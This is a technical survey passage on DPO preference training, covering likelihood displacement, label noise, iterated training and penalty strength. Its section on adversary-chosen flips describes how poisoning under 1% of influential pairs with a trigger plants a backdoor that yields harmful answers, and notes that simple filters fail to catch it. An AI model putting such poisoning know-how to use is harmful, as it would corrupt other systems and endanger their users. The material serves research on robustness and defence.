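Suppose the chosen answer to the egg question is "They keep for a week in the fridge", the rejected one is "They keep for a month in the fridge", and each word is one token. The log-ratios for "They keep for a" cancel in the margin. If "in the fridge" has the same log-ratio in both answers, the margin depends only on "week" and "month". The table shows two policies that reach a margin of 1 at β = 0.1.

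| Policy | Probability of "week" | Probability of "month" | Probability of other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Trained, "week" rises | 0.60 | 0.00001 | 0.40 |
| Trained, "week" falls | 0.05 | 0.0000009 | 0.95 |

Both trained policies have the same DPO loss, although one of them rarely gives the right answer. The loss falls as the log-probability of the chosen response increases relative to that of the rejected one, so a policy can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response drops more.

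The one-word egg pair also needs a very large change at a single position. A margin of 1 at β = 0.1 requires a log-ratio difference of 10, all of which must come from that position. Two unrelated responses of 100 tokens each can reach the same difference with an average change of 0.05 per token, which alters each token's probability by about 5%.

For a log-linear policy, reaching a margin m takes a parameter displacement of at least m/(β‖Δ‖), where Δ is the feature difference between the responses. An edit that makes the responses more alike shrinks Δ, so the parameters must move further to reach the same margin. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about IPO, which sets the same target difference for every pair. If two responses share a long prefix, the remaining tokens have to produce the whole difference.

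### How far an edit can move the policy

At the start of training every pair has a weight of one half, so rewording the chosen response changes the pair's gradient by

−(β/2) · (∇log π_θ(new text | x) − ∇log π_θ(old text | x)).

The rejected response has dropped out. The edit has a small effect at this point if the old and new texts have similar gradients.

The stability argument for label flips extends to edits of this kind. Suppose that the edits move the feature vector of one response by at most s in K of N pairs, and that both training runs stay within a distance R of the reference parameters. Each edit then changes its pair's gradient by at most β · s · (1 + βR/2), compared with 2β for a flip. The resulting bound, derived here under the same assumptions as before, is

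‖θ_edited − θ_clean‖ ≤ (K/N) · β · s · (1 + βR/2) / (β² · c · λ_min + λ).

In the earlier worked example with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, flipping 100 of 10,000 labels could move the parameters by up to 0.20. With R = 5, editing 100 responses by s = 0.1 can move them by at most 0.0125, one-sixteenth as much.

However, s is a distance between features, not a count of changed letters. It may be large when the only edit is inserting "not", and small even when a careful paraphrase changes every word.

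### Why the chosen response can lose probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the training loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

The mechanism is easiest to see with answers of one token. The network turns the prompt into a hidden vector and has an output vector for each token. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden vector, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose that "No" is the chosen answer, "Never" is the rejected one, and training adjusts only the hidden vector. To widen the gap between the two scores, DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the output vector of "No" minus that of "Never".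 The subtraction cancels whatever the two output vectors have in common, including most of the words' negative meaning. If "Never" is the more strongly negative word, the difference points partly towards the output vector of "Yes".

Here is an invented example with two numbers per token:

| Token | Output vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
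| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes (in no pair) | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The table shows the effect of adding the difference between "No" and "Never", which is (1, 1), to the hidden vector once. The log-ratio difference rises by 2, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60. Despite the lower loss, the model now outputs "Yes". Training a real model also adjusts the output vectors, which directly raises "No" and lowers "Never", so displacement is not inevitable.

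In longer responses, the tokens after an edit can lose probability too. Training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability in the chosen response, and lowers it in proportion to one minus its probability in the rejected response. Suppose the token after the edit has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.6 in the rejected one, because the correct text makes it easier to predict. The increase is then proportional to 0.1 and the decrease to 0.4. If the two contexts have similar hidden vectors, both changes affect the token's score in both responses, and the token becomes less likely even after the correct text.

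Razin and colleagues tested the one-token case on statements that a model had to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. For some of their pairs, the table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
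|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The largest fall, in the last row, was benign because the lost probability went to other spellings of the same answer. The catastrophic cases came from pairs whose two responses had similar meanings. Since each run used one prompt and one-token answers, neither conflicts between training examples nor response length can explain the result. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

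### Similar wording and similar representations

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors at all positions in the chosen response, and S_l the same sum for the rejected response. The score is

S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖², which equals S_w · (S_l − S_w).

A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as free parameters and sets some coefficients to one, so it needs an experimental check. Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback, picked groups of 512 pairs ranging from the lowest to the highest scores, and ran DPO on each group separately. On all the models they tested, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores. In the groups with low scores, the chosen responses became more probable.

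Similarity of wording predicted displacement poorly. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues had suggested that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one response into the other. When Razin and colleagues grouped the same data by edit distance, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every group, and the few falls were minor. This does not rule out Pal and colleagues' explanation for pairs that differ by a word or two, because UltraFeedback's responses come from different models and even its most similar pairs may differ in many places.

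The formula suggests that response length is another reason for the mismatch. A pair of identical responses has a CHES score of zero, but the score is large and positive when the rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one and has similar hidden vectors throughout. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors from different responses were positive. Adding a few sentences to the end of a rejected response would therefore usually raise the score, even though the label would still be correct.

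Post-edited translations show that the probabilities of similar texts move together during training. Berger and colleagues used machine translations as the rejected responses and professional corrections of them as the chosen ones. In the German test set, editors had made about 36 changes per 100 words. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections also raised the probability of the uncorrected translations, even though it did not use them. IPO lowered the probability of both but widened the gap between them from 0.049 to 0.134 in average log-probability. The displacement was harmless here, since an automatic measure of translation quality rose from 94.3 to 95.9. Fine-tuning on the corrections before applying a preference loss gave the best results.

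### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues found a harmful case when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were chosen over non-refusals. When both responses were the same type, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

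After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. Few of the labels were clearly wrong, since most pairs compared one acceptable refusal with another. Breaking ties at random gave similar results. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the chosen one, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

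Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lower than pairs with two responses of the same type. Editing a response could therefore do damage without making a label wrong. For example, replacing the harmful answer in each pair with a second, slightly worse refusal would leave the labels correct, but training might then make the model less likely to refuse.

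### Stopping the chosen response from falling

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, penalises the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give the quantity inside σ as

β · (a − b − κ · max(0, −a)),

where a and b are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Once a is negative, this equals β · ((1 + κ)a − b). With κ = 2.5, a loss of 1 nat on the chosen response lowers the penalised margin unless the rejected response loses at least 3.5. Lowering both by the same amount, which costs nothing in ordinary DPO, now raises the loss.

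In the invented example, moving further along the same line reduces the penalised loss only until the probability of "No" has fallen from 0.85 to about 0.76. The penalty also changes the direction of training: as soon as "No" loses any probability, the penalty's gradient pushes it back up. DPO-Positive therefore limits displacement but doesn't rule it out. Cho and colleagues point out that its loss still has DPO's degenerate minimum, where the rejected response has a probability of zero.

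Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, used DPO-Positive to train a Polish language model on 72,000 pairs. They say earlier studies showed that it outperforms DPO, particularly on pairs with small edit distances. Their formula, unlike the one Cho and colleagues give, does not multiply the penalty by β. At the Bielik settings of β = 0.05 and κ = 2.5, a fall of 1 nat in the log-probability of the chosen response therefore subtracts 2.5 from the margin instead of 0.125.

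Another remedy adds ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues warn that this term can outweigh the DPO loss. At β = 0.1, DPO's gradient on the chosen response starts with a weight of 0.05, which shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the fine-tuning term often has a constant weight of 1. The fine-tuning term also keeps pushing the policy towards the chosen text, however far that text is from the reference. In the refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop, but filtering by CHES score raised refusal rates more.

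### Replacing a response with a better or worse one

A direct test of response edits would involve paraphrasing or lightly corrupting one response in each pair, keeping the label, retraining from the same reference policy and measuring how much the policy changes. None of the experiments described here does this. Razin and colleagues compare different sets of existing pairs, and Berger and colleagues do not compare policies trained on edited and unedited versions of the same pairs.

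Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, replace whole responses, a much larger change. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. They then held either the chosen or the rejected response fixed, varied the other, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO.

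| Quality of the varied response | UltraFeedback, rejected varies | UltraFeedback, chosen varies | Open Assistant 2, rejected varies | Open Assistant 2, chosen varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 36.5% | – | 20.9% | – |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% | 19.2% | 15.2% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |
| Best | – | 36.5% | – | 20.9% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. In another comparison, widening the quality gap by swapping only the rejected responses added just 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response dominates. Still, the win rate on UltraFeedback fell with each increase in the rejected response's quality.

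Their theory gives a reason for the asymmetry, although its formula is symmetric. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β).

In this example, a good, a mediocre and a bad answer have reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and β = 1. The table lists the three answers' shares in that order.

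| Change | Shares among chosen responses | Shares among rejected responses | Trained probability of the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Worse chosen responses | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.61 |
| More mediocre rejected responses | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.91 |
| More good rejected responses | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.58 |

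Replacing bad rejected responses with mediocre ones has little effect, because few of the chosen responses are bad or mediocre. Putting good responses among the rejected ones does as much harm as making the chosen responses worse. This fits the refusal experiment, in which the rejected responses were mostly the kind of text the model was supposed to produce.

Pan and colleagues also state that gradient descent does not change the probability of a response that is absent from the data. The one-token experiments contradict this for real networks, because the probability of "Yes" rose. The benchmark results of Pan and colleagues don't depend on the claim.

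The same paper also studies a version of DPO in which the current policy writes the rejected responses during training. For small β, its gradient is approximately that of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. This is a true KL penalty because the rejected responses are sampled from the policy itself. On UltraFeedback, this version reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for fine-tuning alone.

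*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) also emphasises the chosen response. They made a high-quality dataset by taking the best of 16 generated responses as the chosen one, and a low-quality dataset by taking the better of two. A 160-million-parameter model trained with DPO did worse on an equal mixture of the two datasets than on the high-quality data alone, while RLHF did about equally well on both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen response, because the average reward of the rejected responses also differed between the datasets, though by only a third as much as that of the chosen responses.

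Filtered DPO has the current policy write a new response to each prompt before every pass through the data. If a reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, the method drops the pair, even when its label is correct. On questions about helpfulness, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the model it started from 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.3% for ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues argue that the rejected response dominates the loss, which appears to contradict both papers. Much of the disagreement comes from whether changes are measured in probability or log-probability. The loss is equally steep in the log-probabilities of the two responses, but if the chosen response is four times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is four times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the chosen one's. Morimura and colleagues start from the same ratio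 but emphasise the chosen response, because equal and opposite changes in log-probability move its probability four times as much as the rejected one's. Their argument assumes that the gradients of the two responses are nearly at right angles. They checked this assumption on 16 continuations of one short prompt, and it is least likely to hold for pairs that differ by a few words.

Pan and Morimura and their colleagues ask which responses to collect, whereas Cho and colleagues ask how to stop training from lowering the chosen response's probability once the pairs are fixed. Their loss, Bounded DPO, replaces the trained policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of that probability and the reference's. This limits how much training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely. For a single pair and an equal mixture, they prove that the chosen response keeps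 at least half of its reference probability, provided that every training step lowers the loss.

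## Measured damage from wrong labels, random and adversarial

### How common wrong labels are

Papers on noisy preferences often put the share of wrong labels at 20–40%. *ROPO* gives this range for both human and AI annotators. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compiled it from earlier papers. They list a rate of 19–37% for people judging chatbot answers on MT-Bench. Most of the other rates are for machines. AI judges erred on 22% of TL;DR pairs and about 41% of a set that Meta built for helpfulness and safety. Reward models erred on 21–27% of TL;DR pairs and 35% of pairs from WebGPT, a set of answers to questions.

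Each of these rates counts disagreements with some ground truth, such as expert labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a disagreement need not be a mistake. If 75% of careful readers prefer one response, two readers picked at random disagree 37.5% of the time. The rates for reward models are even harder to interpret, because researchers usually score these models against human labels, which also contain errors.

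Gao and colleagues' experimental settings give a rough idea of how much disagreement arises without mistakes. They trained a large "gold" reward model on human votes, then simulated annotators who vote according to its scores, with a temperature that controls how random the votes are. At a temperature of 1, the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Interpolating between their settings gives an estimate that such annotators would vote against the gold model's ranking on about 21% of TL;DR pairs and 29% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts disagreement at about the rates that papers report as noise. This estimate assumes that the gold model's scores are on the right scale. It may also include some real mistakes, since the gold model was trained on votes that contained them.

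DPO needs labels that reflect real disagreement between annotators, because it learns from split votes on similar pairs that a preference is weak. Mistakes on clear pairs make strong preferences look weak. A single "noise" percentage counts both disagreement and mistakes, so it can't show how much a policy would improve if annotators made no mistakes.

The existing disagreement also affects how to interpret experiments that add flips to real data. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH are noisy. If 25% of labels are already wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random raises that share to 35%, and flipping 40% raises it to 45%, which leaves the correct labels only a narrow majority.

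### Random flips in one round of training

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by generating all their labels. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, for each task and had it write eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. The gold reward model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled the pairs, and its labels were correct by definition. They then introduced errors at rates from 5% to 50% and ran DPO with β = 0.5, repeating each run with 5 to 10 random seeds. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to the fine-tuned model's.

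On both summaries and dialogues, win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered it by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the fine-tuned model more than half the time when 45% of labels were wrong. With completely random labels it won less than half the time, so DPO had made the model slightly worse. Ten more points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points only near the top of this range, though *ROPO* repeats the warning without that qualification.

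Errors from the simulated Bradley-Terry annotators, and from annotators who ranked responses by the gold reward plus random noise, did about as much harm as random flips at the same rate. This is surprising, because both kinds of error fall mostly on close pairs, where choosing the worse response should matter less. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, found the same on HH. With 40% of labels wrong, DPO's win rate was 53.4% when the errors were uniform and 53.5% when they fell mainly on close pairs.

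Whether filtering helped depended on the kind of label error. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a wide gap in gold reward, ignoring the observed label. At a threshold of 0.8 for the predicted preference, this filter removed more than half the data but consistently improved the policy when errors fell on close pairs. It did not help with random flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. A real project would have to estimate the gaps with an imperfect reward model.

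*ROPO* reports results for larger models and real labels. The table gives its win rates for ordinary DPO, as judged by GPT-4. These compare DPO's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the dialogue datasets UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison. For TL;DR, they compare DPO's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones.

| Model | Dataset | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
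|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 69.8% | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 63.0% | 56.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback | 60.5% | 56.2% | 54.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca Comparison | 51.1% | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | TL;DR | 56.8% | 42.4% | 35.2% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered win rates by 4 to 8 points on the dialogue datasets and by 13 to 22 on TL;DR. *ROPO* suggests that summarisation is more sensitive to noise because it is a more objective task. But part of the difference comes from the opponents, because a policy that wins 90% of the time can become much worse and still win most comparisons. On UltraFeedback, Mistral's odds of winning fell by half, from 9.6 to 4.8, while on TL;DR they fell from 1.7 to 1.0, a slightly smaller proportional drop. Mistral's starting win rate on UltraFeedback,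 90.6%, is the published score of an existing model, Zephyr-7B, so the first drop in that row compares two separately trained models.

Longer training increases the damage. On TL;DR with clean labels, a second pass through the data raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 49.0% to 53.6%. With 20% of the labels flipped, its win rate fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three, and Mistral's fell from 56.8% to 48.6%. This fits the analysis of the gradient, in which flipped pairs supply a growing share of the total weight as the model learns the correctly labelled ones. After one pass, the flips had lowered Llama's win rate by 6.6 points. The table's figure is 14.4 points, apparently because it compares a later pass on clean data with the first pass on flipped data.

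Zhu and colleagues report a similar decline on HH, where an automatic judge rated 45% of responses safe with 20% of labels flipped, 42% with 30% and 38% with 40%. They did no run without added flips, so the total loss is unknown. They also trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions, with 30% of labels flipped. Ordinary DPO still raised its average score from a separate reward model by 2.18 over the starting policy, and Llama-2-7B's by 2.66.

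### Why moderate noise often costs little

Im and Li offer an explanation for the slow start and the steep end. In their simplified model, each prompt has a fixed feature vector and belongs to one of two groups, each with a different token as the right answer. The vectors in each group cluster around a central direction. Early in DPO training, the learned boundary between the groups depends on the difference between the average vector of prompts labelled one way and the average vector of those labelled the other way.

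Random flips put some vectors from each group into the wrong average. This multiplies the difference between the averages by 1 − 2ε but doesn't turn it in any particular wrong direction. The model therefore draws nearly the same boundary, as long as the reduced difference is still large compared with the sampling error in the averages.

That sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, N. To keep the same accuracy, N must therefore grow in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is also the rate in Im and Li's result. Equivalently, N noisy pairs are worth about N · (1 − 2ε)² clean ones:

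| Flip rate ε | Remaining signal, 1 − 2ε | Clean pairs worth 10,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 3,600 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 |

A flip rate (ε) of 30% does little harm if 1,600 clean pairs would teach the task almost as well as 10,000. Raising the rate to 45% cuts the equivalent number of clean pairs from 1,600 to 100. The flip rate at which accuracy starts to fall steeply therefore depends on how many pairs the task needs. Tasks with well-separated groups need few pairs, so their accuracy stays high until ε is close to one half, then drops steeply to 50%. When the groups overlap, accuracy starts to fall earlier and declines more evenly. Im and Li prove that the average error rate rises in an almost straight line when ε is near one half.

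The formal theorem is much weaker than this description suggests. Under it, the error rate stays close to zero up to a flip rate somewhat below one half, but the conditions as printed require the two groups to point in nearly opposite directions and also limit that angle by the size of the dataset. Both conditions can hold only with more than 26 billion pairs. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any real dataset, though its scaling, which Im and Li checked by experiment, is still useful.

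In simulations with 200 to 2,000 examples, accuracy held up longer with tighter clusters and with more data, as the theory predicts. Im and Li then ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, updating all its parameters, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and two sets of statements about how an AI might behave. The average features of the two groups were 18.3 apart for statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" but only 5.1 apart for those about a "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the first set but soon began to fall almost linearly on the second. IPO behaved similarly.

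Separation depends on the model as well as the data. For the safety statements, it was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. The models with higher separation also tolerated more flipped labels. Im and Li therefore suggest measuring the separation before training and using a noise-tolerant loss if it is low.

These tests measured preference accuracy on answers of a few tokens, and accuracy can stay near 100% even when flipped labels shrink the margins considerably. A policy that writes long answers may need larger margins, particularly where the reference policy favours the worse response. That may be one reason the win rates in *ROPO* had already fallen when 20% of the labels were flipped.

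### Errors that accumulate over repeated rounds

Many developers run DPO in several rounds. After each round, the new policy writes fresh responses, a judge labels them, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tested how random label flips affect this process. They trained Llama 3.2-3B on 12,000 HH prompts with β = 0.1, used a reward model to label the new pairs, and then flipped the same share of labels in every round. The table gives the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

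| Round | No flips | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 56.8% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 61.5% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 63.9% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 49.0% | 42.8% |

With no labels flipped, the policy improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, it improved in the second round and got worse in the third. At a flip rate of 10%, it trailed the clean run by 1.4 points in the first round and 4.2 in the third. At 30%, it trailed by 5.2 points in the first round and 10.7 in the third. At 70%, most labels mark the worse response as preferred, so each round trains the policy further in the wrong direction.

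Fu and Xue give no error bars for these figures. The loss at 10% was 0.5 points in the second round, smaller than in the first, so differences of about a point may be chance. The third-round drop at 10% is more credible because it also appears in other measures. On UltraFeedback prompts, which the model had not trained on, the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1% between the second and third rounds. In a length-controlled comparison with answers from GPT-4.1-nano, it fell from 28.7% to 23.4%.

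Replacing the reference removes the link to the original model. Suppose that round t learns a reward r_t. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r_t/β), so after three rounds the ideal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp((r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/β),

where π_ref is the first reference. If every round learns the same reward, the result is the same as that of a single round with a third of the β. Three rounds at β = 0.1 thus allow as much movement as one round at β = 0.033. An error that recurs in each round moves the policy three times as far.

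Fresh random flips don't recur in this way, because each round draws a new set. On their own, they should slow the improvement rather than reverse it. Fu and Xue attribute the reversal to the reference, which carries errors from one round into the next. Another possible cause is that a better policy writes responses of more similar quality. The two responses in a pair are then harder to tell apart, which in Im and Li's account makes the same flip rate more harmful. Both explanations fit the clean run's steady improvement, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

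### Flips chosen by an adversary

A wrong label does far more damage when an adversary chooses it than when it occurs at random. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of this difference in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, first released in 2024. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 42,537 HH pairs about harmlessness, after changing a small share of them. In the main experiments, they flipped the labels of those pairs and added a fixed trigger to the prompts to create a backdoor, which would make the model give harmful answers only when the trigger appeared. They compared changing randomly selected pairs with changing the pairs they expected to influence training most.

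The table shows how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts were after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

| Share of pairs changed | Random pairs | Influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Changing a random 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, had no visible effect. Changing the same number of influential pairs raised the rating to 3.42, as high as changing 4% at random. At 0.1%, it made no difference whether the pairs were random or influential. The effect of changing the 212 influential pairs also grew with training, with the rating rising from 2.09 after two passes to 3.42 after five.

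In the random column, the rating was lower at 5% than at 4%, but the evaluation used only 200 prompts, so small differences mean little. A second measure, based on a reward model trained on clean data, agrees on the main result but makes the 0.5% attack look weaker. By that measure, the trigger made answers worse by 2.46 points after five passes when influential flips made up 0.5% of pairs, and by 3.02 when random flips made up 4%. Mistral was also harder to affect with so few pairs, scoring 1.62 at 0.5% and 4.57 at 1%. The threshold is therefore better read as between 0.5% and 1% than as exactly 0.5%.

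For ordinary DPO, the lower bounds on the number of poisoned pairs do not rule out attacks of this size. Pathmanathan and colleagues also compare their results with earlier work on RLHF. In that work, a similar backdoor required poisoning about 4% of the data, and choosing pairs by their reward gap didn't help the attacker. They suspect that training in two stages makes RLHF more robust to errors chosen by an attacker. The comparison is between different studies, and DPO and RLHF were about equally vulnerable when the poisoned pairs were selected at random.

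Without a trigger, the attack was much harder. On Mistral, flipping 25% of the pairs, chosen for their influence, did about as much damage as flipping 50% at random. Flipping half the labels at random leaves them with no information, so the attacker needed more than 10,000 flips to cancel the dataset's effect on harmlessness. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical. However, they measured general harmfulness, which almost the whole dataset was meant to reduce. Fewer pairs would oppose an attack on a narrower target, which they did not test.

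The attacker faced two limits: finding the influential pairs required access to a model trained on clean data, and the pairs differed between models. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. But three filters borrowed from image classification worked poorly as defences. Removing the tenth of the pairs with the highest loss, for example, left most of the changed pairs in the data, whether they had been chosen at random or for their influence. All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the training updated only a small set of added parameters, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

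A lower penalty weight β also made the model more vulnerable in backdoor experiments on Llama 2 7B with 4% and 5% of pairs changed. Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that a lower β lets the policy move further from the reference. The result agrees with the ideal case, in which the policy's sensitivity to a changed vote is proportional to 1/β. They show the effect only in plots for one model, so the evidence supports the predicted direction but not the exact 1/β relationship.

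Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger β did not protect against random errors and sometimes lowered the win rate. The two results are compatible. Random flips weaken a preference that the model also learns from correct labels, and a larger β reduces the policy's response to correct and flipped labels alike, so it can't restore the lost signal. No clean pair contains a trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it directly only from the flipped labels. Reducing the response to those labels therefore helps, at least for triggered prompts.

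### Why chosen errors add up

Each flip shifts its pair's gradient by β · Δ, so the effect of many flips depends on how these vectors combine. At the start of training, the clean pairs together push the parameters along (β/2) · ΣΔ. If each label flips with probability ε, the average push becomes

β · (½ − ε) · ΣΔ.

If each label is flipped with the same probability ε, the initial gradient keeps its direction on average, and its length is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Zhu and colleagues describe the error in the gradient in the same way, as each pair's flip probability multiplied by the change a flip would cause, averaged over the data. When the flip probability is the same for every pair, the average error points in the opposite direction to the initial gradient. Any error in other directions comes from chance in which pairs are flipped, and it mostly cancels out across pairs.

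In an invented example, half the pairs push one way along some direction and half push the other, and each flip shifts the balance by one unit. Random flips partly cancel, so 212 of them typically shift the balance by √212, or about 15 units. An attacker who flips 212 pairs that all push the same way shifts it by 212 units. It would take about 45,000 random flips to typically produce a shift that large, which is more than the number of pairs in the dataset.

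Choosing which pairs to alter gave a smaller measured advantage than in this example, roughly eightfold with a trigger and twofold without one. With a trigger, even randomly selected pairs share a feature that no clean pair has, so their effects already add up to some extent. Without one, the target was the general preference for harmless answers, and every flip of a correct label weakens that preference a little, however the attacker selects it. Choosing should help most against a narrow preference, like the food-storage advice in the earlier example. Im and Li likewise expect a higher error rate in their own setting if an adversary, rather than chance, determines which labels are wrong. They expect the increase to depend on the geometry of the data but do not prove how large it would be.

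## Measured effects of penalty strength and reference policy

In theory, a fully trained policy reacts less to each label when β is larger, and the backdoor experiments were consistent with this. But a larger β also makes the policy learn less from correct labels. Most experiments that vary β measure this second effect by comparing the quality of the policy's answers on untampered data.

### How low β can go

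Liu and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback with a range of KL penalty strengths. They started from the supervised fine-tuned version of each model and also used it as the reference policy. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
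| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | – | – | Degenerate |

The usual penalty strength, β = 0.1, was too high for all three models. Lowering it generally helped up to a point, but going slightly further did harm. Tulu 2 did best at β = 0.02, fell below its starting score at 0.01 and broke down at 0.005. The benchmark has only 804 prompts, so differences of about a point may be due to chance and the exact optimum is uncertain. Liu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss instead of the last one, which may have hidden some of the damage at low β.

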